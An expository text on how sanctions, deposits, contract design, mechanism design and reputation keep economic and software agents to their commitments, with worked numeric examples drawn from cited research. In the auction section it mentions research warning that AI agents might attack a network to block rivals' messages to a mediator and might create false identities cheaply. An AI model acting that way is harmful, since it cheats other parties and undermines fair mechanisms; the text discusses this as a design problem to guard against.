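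Damages are cheap for honest agents because nobody has to set money aside until something goes wrong. But violators pay them late. If an agent's discount factor δ is 0.9 per month, damages of 100 due in a year count as only 28 today. Damages also depend on victims claiming them. If a breach costs each victim 20 and gains the violator 15 per victim, full compensation would deter it if every victim sued. If only half sue, the violator expects to pay just 10 per victim, which is less than it gains.

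### When the violator can't pay

A delivery company has assets of 50. It can gain 60 by selling a customer's goods instead of delivering them, and it passes the 60 to its owner at once. The owner has limited liability, so he risks only the money he put into the company. However much a court orders the company to pay, it can collect only 50. The company and its owner are therefore 10 better off between them, even if they are certain to be caught. The deterrence inequality would require a detection gap of 1.2, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

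If the court can also recover the 60 from the owner, a breach can cost the company and its owner up to 110 in total. That deters them if detection is certain. But with a detection gap of one half, they expect to lose at most 55, which is still less than the gain.

An owner can create this problem on purpose by giving each of his agents its own company that holds very little money. Hadfield and colleagues feared that owners would use new legal persons in much the same way.

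A customer can protect herself by asking for a deposit of 60 before she hands over the goods. The company has only 50, so it must raise the other 10 from its owner or a lender, or take smaller jobs. The deposit stops the company from taking a job for which it has too little to lose and keeps the money where the owner can't move it, though it doesn't give the company more to lose.

The deposit has to cover everything the company could take at once. If one deposit of 60 backs ten deliveries on the same day, the company can sell all ten loads for 600 and forfeit 60. A separate deposit of 60 for each delivery would prevent this but tie up 600.

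Posting a deposit has a cost even if nobody breaks a promise, because the money is tied up. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, measure this cost by the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. At 5% a year, a deposit of 60 costs 3 a year, or about 0.06 for a week-long job. Few companies would refuse a profitable delivery over 0.06. But a company that earned 2 a year from a customer who wanted the deposit all year would lose 1 a year by serving that customer.

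### When the agent is a program that owns nothing

A fine on Rose's program comes out of Rose's account. Whether the fine changes what the program does depends on how the program makes its choices.

If Rose has told the program to maximize her profit after fines, a fine of 60 will deter it from a breach worth 40, as long as it has information about the fine and predicts that it will be caught. If she has told it only to find the lowest price, the fine won't affect its choice. A loss can still affect such a program if it interferes with its task, as Arbel and colleagues argued. For example, a program that needs a deposit to trade can't complete its purchase after forfeiting that deposit.

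If a program doesn't take fines into account when it acts, a fine works only through its owner, Rose, who may take a while to notice. Suppose her program makes 200 purchases a day, breaks its promise in one out of ten, and incurs a fine of 5 each time. If she checks her account once a month, the program will have broken 600 promises and she will have paid 3,000 in fines before she sees a reason to change its instructions.

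A small deposit would limit the damage better than a large monthly bill. If the marketplace deducts each fine from a deposit of 50 and suspends the account when the deposit runs out, the program has to stop after ten breaches. This prevents further breaches rather than deterring them, so it works even if neither Rose nor the program responds to the fines.

### Why withdrawing should sometimes be affordable

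The penalty for breaking a promise should not always be larger than the gain, because circumstances change and sometimes both parties would do better if one of them could leave. A contract could list the events that release each party, but Sandholm and Lesser (2001) point out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that the parties may not foresee every event, and that the list grows very quickly when combinations of events matter. They also note that if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about whether it happened.

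Sandholm and Lesser propose a levelled commitment contract, which lets either party withdraw for any reason by paying the other a penalty agreed in advance. The higher the penalty, the closer the contract is to binding.

Their main example applies to any service. Suppose Rose needs a load delivered and Bill has room in his van for one load. If they wait, each will get an offer from somebody else. Rose's cheapest offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and Bill's best offer anything from 0 to 110. By waiting, Rose expects to pay 50 and Bill expects to earn 55. No binding contract suits them both, because Rose won't agree to pay more than 50 and Bill won't accept less than 55.

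Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5. Rose can withdraw by paying Bill 30, and Bill can withdraw by paying Rose 20. Each learns their own outside offer but not the other's, and Bill has to decide first.

1. If Bill stays, Rose withdraws when her outside offer plus the penalty of 30 comes to less than 52.5. Her offer must be below 22.5, which has a probability of 22.5%.
2. If Bill withdraws, he gets his outside offer minus 20.
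3. If he stays, there is a 22.5% chance that Rose will pay him 30 and leave him free to take his outside offer. Otherwise he earns 52.5.
4. Comparing these, Bill does better by withdrawing if his outside offer is above about 87, which has a probability of about 21%.
5. Averaged over all the possible offers, Rose expects to pay 45.8 and Bill expects to earn 61.7.

Bill and Rose both expect to do better than they would by waiting. Suppose somebody offers Bill 100, and Rose can get her load delivered elsewhere for 50. Bill withdraws, pays Rose a penalty of 20, and keeps 80 instead of 52.5. After receiving the penalty, Rose pays a net 30 for delivery instead of 52.5.

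Some withdrawals hurt one party more than they help the other. If Bill's outside offer is 90 and Rose's cheapest alternative costs 95, he gains 17.5 by withdrawing and she loses 22.5. The parties may also keep a contract that both would be better off without. With an offer of 80, Bill would have 60 after paying the penalty, which is more than the 52.5 he gets under the contract. But staying is worth 65.4 to him on average, because Rose might withdraw and pay him the penalty instead. If her alternative costs 30, she won't withdraw either, and both will lose by staying. Sandholm and Lesser prove that even when agents hold out in this way, levelled commitment can make deals possible that no binding contract could.

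The penalty must be neither too low nor too high. If Rose's penalty is so high that she will never withdraw, a contract at a price of 52.5 suits both her and Bill only if his penalty is between 2.5 and about 34. Below that range, Rose gets too little when he leaves. Above it, he can't leave often enough to make up for accepting less than 55.

The contract avoids many of the problems of measurement because nobody has to find out what Bill was offered or why he left. It still needs enforcement, because if Bill could leave without paying the 20, he would again be making only a promise. A price for withdrawing suits losses that money can repair, but it would be a poor way to deal with a courier who secretly sells the load.

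The right penalty may also depend on circumstances. Excelente-Toledo, Bourne and Jennings (2001), in *Reasoning About Commitments and Penalties for Coordination Between Autonomous Agents*, expected agents to coordinate better if they could adjust both how firmly they were committed and the penalty for withdrawing. They tested this in a simulated grid world with total, partial and loose commitments and fixed, partial and sunk-cost sanctions. In a real market, the parties would also have to agree on who could change the penalty. Otherwise Rose could wait until Bill had turned down his other offers and then raise the penalty for leaving.

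### When punishing is costly for the punisher

Someone has to impose the sanction, and this can take time and money or provoke retaliation. By then the breach has already happened, so an enforcer who considers only the immediate consequences will not punish it.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, model a group of producers who repeatedly decide how much to contribute. Each producer's contributions benefit the other producers and an enforcer. In every period, the enforcer sees what each producer contributed and decides how much to spend on punishing them. She punishes a producer who contributes too little because otherwise all the producers would stop contributing.

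Suppose cooperation is worth 2 per period to the enforcer and to each producer, and everyone has a discount factor δ of 0.9. All future cooperation is worth 18 to the enforcer today, so she will spend up to 18 on punishing an offender. If each unit she spends reduces the offender's payoff by 3, she can inflict a loss of 54.

Adding a punishment by the community, such as suspending cooperation for five periods after an offence, would reduce the offender's total loss from 54 to 39.3. The offender and the enforcer would each lose 7.4 from the suspension. The future the enforcer is protecting would then be worth only 10.6, and she would spend no more than that on punishing the offender. The offender would therefore lose 31.9 from the enforcer's punishment and 7.4 from the suspension.

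These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning comes from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main result. Enforcers who are effective enough sustain the most cooperation by punishing an offender once, as harshly as they are willing to, after which everyone goes back to cooperating. Spreading the punishment over several periods works less well because the offender is less willing to cooperate while it lasts.

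The result changes when enforcers are less effective. If each unit the enforcer spends reduces the offender's payoff by only 0.5, the enforcer alone can inflict a loss of 9, but the offender loses 12.7 if the community also suspends cooperation. In the full model, the best arrangement in such cases adds a more targeted penalty than a general suspension. The offender may have to contribute more than the others in the next period, or the group may exclude the offender from the benefits of cooperation.

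The enforcer's incentive still depends on a drastic threat. If she fails to punish, the producers must stop cooperating, although they would all rather carry on. Rasmusen's partners had a similar reason to cancel their agreement after missing the target. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that other researchers have criticized such threats because the group would want to renegotiate. They also suggest a hierarchy in which senior enforcers discipline junior ones and only those at the top answer to the community.

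Using enforcers reduces the harm that accidents do. If a community responds to every offence by withdrawing cooperation, one mistake can end cooperation for everyone. With an enforcer, cooperation ends for everyone only if a producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then mistakenly fails to respond.

### Agreeing on the penalty beforehand

Victims have more reason to pursue a violator if they receive the penalty as compensation. Han and co-authors have studied agreements with such compensation using evolutionary models, in which agents tend to copy strategies that earn more rather than calculate the best one.

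*The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012) models pairs of agents who play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Before playing, some agents ask the other player to commit to cooperating, and they won't play with anyone who refuses. Proposing the agreement costs a little, and a player who accepts it and then defects has to pay the proposer a penalty.

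With a penalty of 4 and a proposing cost of 0.05, the population consisted entirely of proposers 77% of the time, entirely of defectors who refuse to commit 19% of the time, and entirely of defectors who commit and then cheat only 2% of the time. Proposers prevailed even though agents had no reputations and didn't play each other repeatedly.

Han and colleagues conclude that cooperation can emerge if the penalty is large enough compared with the cost of managing the agreement, but in their formulas the required penalty also depends on the game's payoffs. With these payoffs, proposers tend to replace cheats once the penalty is above about 1.04, of which the proposing cost accounts for only about 0.04. Even with no proposing cost, a penalty of 0.5 would be too small.

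Agents can also free-ride by leaving others to arrange agreements. A later model in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) adds agents who cooperate if someone else proposes an agreement but never propose one themselves. Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other player 4. Proposers can compete with free-riders and defectors if arranging the agreement costs less than 2 and the compensation is more than 1 plus three quarters of the arrangement cost. If the arrangement costs 1, for example, the compensation must be above 1.75. Raising the compensation much further makes little difference, so the arrangement cost then matters more.

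Proposers can also insist on sharing the arrangement cost, so that free-riders must either pay their share or go without the agreement. In the same example, agreements then remain viable up to an arrangement cost of 6 instead of 2, and an agreement that costs 1 to arrange needs compensation of only 1.25.

Han and colleagues also compared these agreements with costly punishment, in which agents pay to punish defectors without any prior agreement. When the cost was only 0.05, the punishment had to be about 14 to produce as much cooperation as the agreements did. The agreements have the advantage that victims receive compensation and proposers can avoid players who refuse to commit. But costly punishment worked better when arranging an agreement was expensive and proposers bore the whole cost, because it also hurt the free-riders.

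Compensation must be twice as large if victims receive it only half the time. The models don't specify who makes violators pay. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) gives this job to an institution, and everyone who joins an agreement shares a fee to maintain it. The institution has a fixed budget per agent to reward those who keep the agreement or punish those who break it.

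Given a large enough budget, rewards produced more cooperation than punishments. The payoffs suggest that this is because rewards also make joining more attractive, by helping to cover the fee. For agents who have already joined, a reward of 2 for keeping the agreement gives the same incentive as a fine of 2 for breaking it. Han found that spending part of the budget on rewarding agents just for joining could also increase cooperation, whether the rest went on rewards or on punishments.

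This comparison assumes that taking 2 from a violator costs the institution as much as paying 2 to an honest agent, but confiscating a deposit may cost almost nothing. Where most agents keep their promises, an institution also pays rewards constantly but rarely has to punish anyone, so fines could be cheaper.

### Letting code collect the penalty

A contract program that holds a deposit avoids the problem of the unwilling punisher, because it confiscates the deposit automatically once it receives valid evidence of a breach. The program loses nothing by punishing, so enforcement doesn't require threatening the punisher with the collapse of cooperation. The violator also can't negotiate for leniency after the breach.

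But the program also confiscates deposits after mistaken findings. A human enforcer might forgive an operator who ran two copies of a program by accident, but the contract program checks only the signatures. If an honest agent has a 1% chance each month of losing a deposit of 60 by mistake, and replaces it each time, it loses about 7.2 a year on average, more than twice the interest of 3 it gives up.

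One remedy is to wait before confiscating the deposit, so that the accused can appeal. But someone then has to judge the appeal and needs a reason to do it well, which brings back part of the problem the program was supposed to solve. Another remedy is to confiscate the whole deposit only for conduct that is very unlikely to be an accident, and a small part of it for anything honest agents sometimes do.

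Somebody must also report the breach to the program. Offering the victim part of the deposit encourages reporting, but it also encourages false reports unless the evidence is hard to fake, such as a pair of contradictory signatures.

### Making an attack costly for the attacker alone

On a blockchain, the code that confiscates deposits runs on the participants' own computers. If enough participants join an attack, they may be able to interfere with their own punishment. Budish and colleagues consider attacks that let someone spend the same money twice, and ask when a blockchain can still make them expensive for the attacker without hurting honest participants.

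Bitcoin relies on a less precise deterrent. A participant's influence over its transaction history depends on computing power, and Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued that a powerful attacker would damage the value of their own wealth. But there is little evidence that spending the same money twice makes a currency's price collapse. The community could also change the calculation that Bitcoin's specialized machines perform, which would make the attacker's machines worthless. Either a price collapse or a new calculation would hurt honest participants as well.

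A general loss of this kind is also weak protection against bribery. If a participant expects the attack to succeed with or without him, he expects the price to fall either way, so even a small bribe is worth taking. If he would lose his own deposit for taking part, the bribe has to be larger than the deposit. Budish and colleagues attribute this argument to earlier work by Deb and others.

An attack can be cheap if no penalty follows, because the attacker needs its machines or deposits only while the attack lasts. Suppose participants together earn 100 an hour, which in a competitive market is roughly what it costs to supply their resources. An attacker who needs less than twice those resources for three hours pays less than 600, even if the resources are worth a million. If deposits can be confiscated, the attacker risks its full deposit instead of a few hours' interest on it.

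Budish and colleagues prove that whether this is possible depends on how reliably participants stay online and how long messages can take.

| Conditions | Size at which an attacker may escape targeted punishment | What the best designs do about smaller attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, but honest participants may go offline | Half of the resources | Prevent the attack |
| Honest participants stay online, but delays have no known limit | One third | Prevent the attack |
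| Honest participants stay online, and delays have a known limit | Two thirds | Prevent the attack below one third, and confiscate deposits above it |

A blockchain can fail and still punish those responsible only under the conditions in the last row. Going offline matters because two equal groups can each claim that the other's messages never arrived, as in the failures that Sheng and colleagues studied. Any rule that punished the liars would punish the honest group if their roles were reversed.

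Unlimited delays cause a different problem. Suppose there are three equal groups, one of attackers and two of honest agents. The attackers can communicate with both honest groups, but the honest groups can't communicate with each other. The attackers help each honest group confirm a different history. The evidence against them exists, but the honest groups may not compare records for a long time, and the attackers can sell what they own before then.

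Confiscation therefore requires honest participants to receive proof of guilt before the attackers can withdraw their deposits, and then to agree on who loses what while the attackers try to stop them. Casper's contradictory votes provide the proof, but they don't guarantee that it arrives in time or that honest participants can agree. Budish and colleagues show that Tendermint, an existing two-round voting system, can fail to deliver the proof in time, and that adding a third round solves this if the attackers hold less than two thirds of the deposits.

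The need to act in time also explains why Ethereum, a blockchain that has used deposits since 2022, makes participants wait a long time to withdraw them. The wait must cover the time honest participants might need to contact one another in an emergency, which could be days or weeks. Likewise, a deposit won't deter the delivery company if it can take the money back before the customer discovers that her goods are missing. A longer wait makes the deposit more reliable but ties up honest agents' money for longer.

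A blockchain can be designed to punish even larger attackers, but then smaller ones can halt it. For example, if it requires more votes to confirm a history, it might stop working when attackers hold a fifth of the deposits, but it could punish attackers who hold up to four fifths.

These results show when an attacker will lose something, but not whether the loss will be enough to deter it. In this model, an attack is expensive if the attacker suffers any economic consequences afterwards. An attacker who expects to steal more than its deposits are worth may still go ahead, as the delivery company did when it had assets of 50 and stood to gain 60.

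## What does classical mechanism design assume about enforcement?

Deposits, fines and exclusion apply after an agent has made a promise. Mechanism design covers the earlier step of choosing rules for a group in which each member knows something the others don't, such as how much a machine is worth to her. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the theory to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The designer doesn't know what the participants know, so the rules must give them a reason to reveal it.

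Suppose an auctioneer wants to sell a packing machine to whoever values it most. If the winner has to pay their own bid, everyone will bid less than the machine is worth to them. In a second-price auction, bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Rose values the machine at 100 and Bill values it at 80. If both bid honestly, Rose wins, pays 80 and is 20 better off. Bidding 90 would have made no difference to her, and bidding 70 would have lost her the machine. Bill could have won by bidding 110, but he would have paid 100 for a machine worth 80 to him. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, so honest bidding is best whatever the others do. Economists call such a mechanism strategy-proof.

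### Why the theory can concentrate on honest reports

A designer could choose among countless auctions, votes and bargaining procedures, but the revelation principle makes the search manageable. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a simpler mechanism that asks agents for their private information, in which answering honestly is an equilibrium that produces the same outcomes.

To see why, take an auction in which the winner pays their own bid. Suppose Rose and Bill each know only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, each bids half of what the machine is worth to them. Now suppose they report their values to a program, which bids half of each reported value on their behalf. If Rose's value is 100 and she could gain by reporting 80, she could also have gained in the original auction by bidding 40 instead of 50, so 50 wouldn't have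 been her best bid. Myerson (2007) makes the same point in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, observing that nobody can gain by lying to himself.

Myerson uses the principle to find the limits of bargaining. A seller values an object at either 0 or 80, and a buyer values it at either 100 or 20. All four combinations are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. Both could gain from a trade unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. A mediator might ask both traders for their values and set the price halfway between the values they report. But if the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of 0 expects to make 30 by admitting it and 45 by claiming 80.

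The best plan sets a price of 50 when the reports are 0 and 100. The price is 20 when they are 0 and 20, and 80 when they are 80 and 100, but in both cases the plan allows trade only five times out of six. A seller with a value of 0 then expects to earn 33.3 whether he lies or not. The plan misses a worthwhile trade in one meeting out of twelve, and by the revelation principle no other bargaining procedure can miss fewer.

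### What the textbook model takes for granted

These results rest on four assumptions about what happens beyond the messages themselves. Each assumption takes the place of one of the three conditions on a sanction.

| Assumption | In the auction | Condition it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| The designer knows who is taking part and how many they are | Rose and Bill are two people with one bid each | Attributable |
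| Messages arrive and stay on record | Rose can't deny that she bid 100 | Measurable |
| Everyone carries out the outcome and the payments | Rose takes the machine and pays 80 | Costly |
| The designer keeps to the rules | The auctioneer charges the true second-highest bid | Measurable, for the auctioneer's own conduct |

The third assumption makes a sanction unnecessary because it rules out refusing to pay. The fourth concerns the auctioneer. The bidders know who he is but may be unable to tell whether he followed the rules.

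A signature can stop Rose from denying her bid, but it can't prove that the bid arrived. If Bill blocks her message, or bribes the auctioneer to say it came too late, he wins the machine and pays nothing because no other bid remains. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that AI agents might attack a network to keep their rivals' messages from reaching a mediator.

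### When the winner doesn't pay

In the standard auction, Rose never regrets winning, because the price can't exceed what the machine is worth to her. But suppose she discovers afterwards that the machine won't fit into her warehouse without expensive alterations, so it is worth only 60 to her. Paying the price of 80 would leave her 20 worse off, so she will walk away unless doing so would lose her a deposit of at least 20.

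Being able to walk away also changes what Rose bids. Suppose she knew that the machine was equally likely to be worth 140 or 60 to her, an average of 100. If she had to pay whatever happened, she would bid 100. If she could walk away for nothing, she would bid 140, because at any lower price she would gain in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one. With a deposit of 20, which is enough to make her pay 80, she would still bid 120. The deposit would have to be at least 40 for her to bid honestly, at 100.

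### When one bidder pretends to be two

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism extends the second-price auction to several items that bidders may want together. It allocates the items to maximize the total value reported in the bids, and charges each bidder for the loss her presence causes the others. With a single machine, Rose pays 80, as in the second-price auction, because without her Bill would have had a machine worth 80 to him.

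Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, show that a bidder can defeat this mechanism with a second email address. In their example, one bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14. Her rival wants only the pair, which is worth 12 to him. If she bids under one name, she wins both items and pays 12. If she bids 7 for one item under her own name and 7 for the other under a false name, each name wins an item. If one of the names were absent, the rival would win the pair, worth 12. When both take part, the participants other than that name get only one item, worth 7. Each name therefore pays the difference of 5, and she pays 10 in total.

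Yokoo and colleagues also prove that no auction for combinations of items can both resist false names and always give the items to those who value them most. With the same numbers, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose two different people each want one item, worth 7 to them, and the rival still wants the pair at 12. An efficient auction gives the items to the two people.
2. Either of them would still win with a value just above 5, and the auction couldn't charge her more than that value. It can't charge her more when her value is 7 either, or she would claim the lower one. So the two pay about 10 between them at most.
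3. A single bidder who values each item at 7 could pose as these two people, so the auction can't charge her more than about 10 for both.
4. Now take a bidder who values each item at 5.50, or 11 for the pair. An efficient auction gives the pair to the rival. But if she claims that each item is worth 7 to her, she gets both for about 10 and gains 1 by lying.

The problem arises because the rival wants the items only as a pair. Yokoo and colleagues show that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is safe when each bidder regards the items as substitutes, as when a seller offers identical units and each is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. In the auction for one machine, Rose would gain nothing by bidding under a second name, since the extra bid could only raise her price. Where the problem does arise, a designer can give up some efficiency to protect against false names. *Robust Combinatorial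 Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that resists them and did better in simulations than always selling everything as one bundle.

Making names expensive to register would also help. The false name saves the bidder 2, so she wouldn't use it if registration cost more than that. Checking that each name belongs to a different bidder may be harder when the bidders are programs, and Sun and colleagues consider it impractical because bots can create false identities more easily than people can.

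### When the auctioneer cheats

In a second-price auction, Rose bids 100 and Bill bids 80, but the auctioneer tells Rose that the second-highest bid was 99. She pays 99 and sees exactly what she would have seen if Bill had bid 99. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a deviation "safe" when everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, as here, and call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe deviation. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

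An innocent explanation may be unlikely. A bidder who pays 99% of her bid in twenty auctions in a row has good reason to be suspicious, although any one of those prices could be honest. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) predicts that the problem will be worse where bidders get little feedback, don't attend in person, or deal with a seller who has little reputation to lose.

If Rose expects the auctioneer to charge her full bid, she will bid less than 100, as she would in a first-price auction. The auctioneer then gains nothing from promising a second-price auction. Akbarpour and Li point out that if an equilibrium involves a safe deviation from a promise, the auctioneer could produce the same result by making a different promise and keeping it.

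An auction that maximizes revenue can have any two of three desirable properties but not all three. The proof assumes that only the winner pays, the bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, and the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately.

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
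| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so she would notice if the auctioneer overcharged her. The ascending auction is credible because the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose the price has reached 80 and Bill has dropped out. The auctioneer knows only that Rose's limit is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 100. He can sell to her now for 80. If he invents a rival and pushes the price to 90, she will stay in only half the time, so he will make 45 on average.

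Credibility in this sense also requires the auction to end when the auctioneer says it has. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) objects that a seller could return to a bidder with a new offer, under an alias or through a delegate.

Online advertising exchanges have faced this choice. They must sell each advertising space within milliseconds, which rules out an ascending auction. According to *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), a desire for transparency led major exchanges to switch from second-price to first-price auctions. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) interprets the US Department of Justice's 2023 suit against Google as a claim that Google harmed buyers and users by manipulating auctions it ran.

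The 2020 paper also proposes a way around the trilemma. Bidders first submit cryptographically locked bids, then reveal them in a second round, so the auctioneer can't invent a bid of 99 after seeing that Rose bid 100. He could still submit several locked bids of his own and reveal only the most useful one, so the auction must penalize bids that are never revealed. The auction is credible only if the bidders' values follow certain distributions. The 2023 paper lets bidders broadcast messages to everyone instead of communicating only through the auctioneer.

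### Auctions for places on a blockchain

Software agents already bid in auctions where the auctioneer has a strong incentive to cheat. On Ethereum, companies called builders decide which transactions go into the next block. Traders called searchers look for profitable opportunities, such as a price difference between two exchanges, and bid for a place in the block. The builder sees the proposed trade as well as the bid, so it can copy the trade and keep the profit.

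*Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, models this choice. A builder that copies a searcher's trade gives up the searcher's bid, so the builder profits only if it can capture more than the bid from the trade. The post estimates that builders could capture 74% of the profit from one common type of trade. If such a trade is worth 100 and the searcher bids 67, the builder gains 7 by copying it. The searcher can remove the incentive to copy by bidding 74, but then keeps only 26.

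The data cover 2.2 million transactions between September 2024 and August 2025, for which searchers paid $101.3 million in tips. The post estimates that builders could have gained a further $49.4 million by copying trades whenever doing so was profitable, but it doesn't show that any builder did. The estimate assumes that bids on the most valuable trades level off because searchers are bidding just enough to deter copying. If they level off for another reason, the 74% figure could be wrong.

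When a builder copies a searcher's trade, it looks to the searcher like a lost auction. Fear of losing future business might still keep builders honest. The largest builder, beaverbuild, earned 3.74 million a month in tips. According to the post, beaverbuild would need an annual discount factor of at least 0.65 to stay honest if searchers had a 10% chance of detecting a breach, and at least 0.96 if they had a 1% chance.

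But this calculation compares one month's income with the 10.1 million that beaverbuild could have gained by cheating over the whole dataset. If it was active for all twelve months, its average gain would be about 0.84 million a month. The required discount factors would then fall to about 0.01 and 0.59, so the threat of losing business may restrain builders much better than the post concludes.

One service, BuilderNet, uses secure hardware that prevents its operator from seeing trades in a form it could copy. Searchers who used it bid only 12.3% of their trades' value, and many of those trades would have been easy to copy elsewhere. The post interprets the low bids as a sign that searchers trust the hardware. But searchers choose which trades to send to BuilderNet, so the low bids may partly reflect a different mix of trades.

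Sun and colleagues see a similar weakness in research on cooperation among AI agents, which often assumes a trustworthy mediator. For example, agents that want to keep their internal settings private might have a mediator vouch for them, but the mediator could take bribes to misreport those settings. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for trust, but in 2023 they made even small AI models such as GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Most working systems therefore relied on monitoring and penalties.

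### What the wider theory covers

The textbook auction ignores enforcement, but other parts of mechanism design drop its assumptions one by one. In 1982 Myerson extended the revelation principle to agents that take hidden actions as well as hold private information. In this version, the mediator also recommends an action to each agent, and the plan must give agents an incentive both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation.

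Myerson's 2007 lecture gives an example. A project costs investors 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds half the time if the manager is diligent. If he abuses his position, he gains 30 but the project succeeds only a quarter of the time. The investors see only whether it succeeds. They can pay him for success and take his collateral after a failure. Abuse raises the chance of failure by a quarter, so he will be diligent only if

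**¼ × (pay for success + collateral) ≥ 30**

This is the deterrence inequality again, with a detection gap of 1/4. Pay and collateral must total at least 120. If the manager has no collateral, the investors must promise him 120 for success, which costs them 60 on average. A diligently managed project earns only 20 on average before they pay him, so they lose 40 on average. They break even only if he puts up collateral of 40.

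Other work allows participants to prove part of what they say. Ball and Kattwinkel mention sellers that give a discount only after seeing a student card, which someone who isn't a student may be unable to produce. Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) studies cases where the truth about an agent limits what it can claim, and identifies when the revelation principle still holds.

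An example shows how the principle can fail. Suppose couriers have bronze, silver or gold records, and each can exaggerate its record by one grade but not two. A customer wants to hire only silver and gold couriers. If she hires everyone who claims silver or gold, the bronze couriers will claim silver. If she hires only those who claim gold, the silver couriers will claim gold and get the job, but the bronze ones can't claim gold. She therefore gets the couriers she wants only if the silver ones lie. The principle would hold if any courier that could pass for silver could also make every claim a real silver courier can make.

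*Implementation with Partial Verification* (Nirvikar Singh and Donald Wittman, 2001) shows that partial verification can also allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller where it would otherwise be impossible. In Myerson's bargaining example, if a seller had to prove a value of 80 before claiming it and a buyer had to prove a value of 20, the mediator could split the difference without missing any worthwhile trades.

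A third line of work drops the assumption that the designer keeps to the rules. Myerson's bargaining plan needs this assumption because it sometimes forbids a trade that both traders want. If the mediator always allowed such trades, a seller who values the object at 0 would expect to gain 35 by reporting honestly and 40 by claiming to value it at 80, so he would lie. Akbarpour and Li cite several studies of a related problem, in which a seller who fails to sell an object can't commit not to offer it again later.

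Hurwicz eventually applied the same reasoning to institutions. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) reviews his theory that the rules of an institution need enforcement within a larger game. On this view, a designer should account for the incentives of auctioneers, judges and inspectors. The three conditions become constraints on the choice of rules, alongside honest reporting. A designer might have to require a deposit of 40 from Rose, charge for each extra name, and choose an auction whose rules the auctioneer has no reason to break. Sometimes no efficient mechanism satisfies every constraint, as when bidders can create false names for free and some of them want items only as a pair.

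## When is reputation enough to keep agents to their commitments?

A seller may keep her promises without a deposit, a court or a carefully designed auction because she wants people to keep buying from her. Reputation can meet all three conditions on a sanction. If she always trades under the same name, others can trace a breach to her. Her customers' ratings measure how well she kept her promises, and bad ratings cost her business.

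Reputation can fail to keep a seller to her commitments because she may change her name, her customers may lie, or the lost business may be worth less than what she gained by cheating.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose Rose swaps caps with somebody every week. As before, she gets 3 from a swap, 5 if she ends up with both caps, and 1 if both sides keep their own. If she cheats once, everyone hears about it and nobody trusts her name again. Cheating then gains her 2 today and costs her 2 in every later week. In today's terms the losses are 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ ÷ (1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

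**2δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ ½**

Rose would gain 2 by cheating. With a δ of 0.6 she would lose 3 in today's terms, so she stays honest, but with a δ of 0.4 she would lose only 1.33, so she cheats.

The threshold depends on how widely news of cheating spreads. Suppose Rose swaps with ten people in turn, and Bill tells nobody that she cheated him. Only Bill stops trusting her, and she meets him every tenth week, so the condition becomes δ¹⁰ ≥ ½ and her weekly δ must be at least 0.93. If Bill always tells the other nine, ½ is enough again. If the news has only an even chance of getting out, but reaches everyone when it does, she needs a δ of at least ⅔.

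Distrusting a name forever is harsh when ratings can be wrong. If couriers lose one parcel in a hundred and customers blame the seller, about 63% of honest sellers will be distrusted within a hundred sales. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter cheating. With a δ of 0.9, Rose loses 1.8 in today's terms from one week of distrust, which is slightly too little to deter her, and 3.42 from two weeks, which is enough.

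### When a new name is cheap

Now suppose that Rose can buy a new name next week for a price k, and that people trust it at once. Cheating still gains her 2 today, but all it costs her is the price of the name. She stays honest only if

**δ × k ≥ 2**

If names are free, the left side is zero and Rose will cheat however patient she is. With a δ of 0.9, a name would have to cost at least 2.22 to deter her. However expensive names are, δ must also be at least ½, because Rose can always cheat and keep the bad name.

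Programs can open accounts very quickly, so a new name may cost many software agents almost nothing. Thick identification would in principle let a bad record follow a program's goals from one name to the next, but ratings attach to names rather than to goals.

Traders can respond by distrusting every new name. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players who already have a good reputation. These dues take the place of k because anyone who abandons a bad name has to accept the poor treatment again, and a great deal of cooperation can survive as a result.

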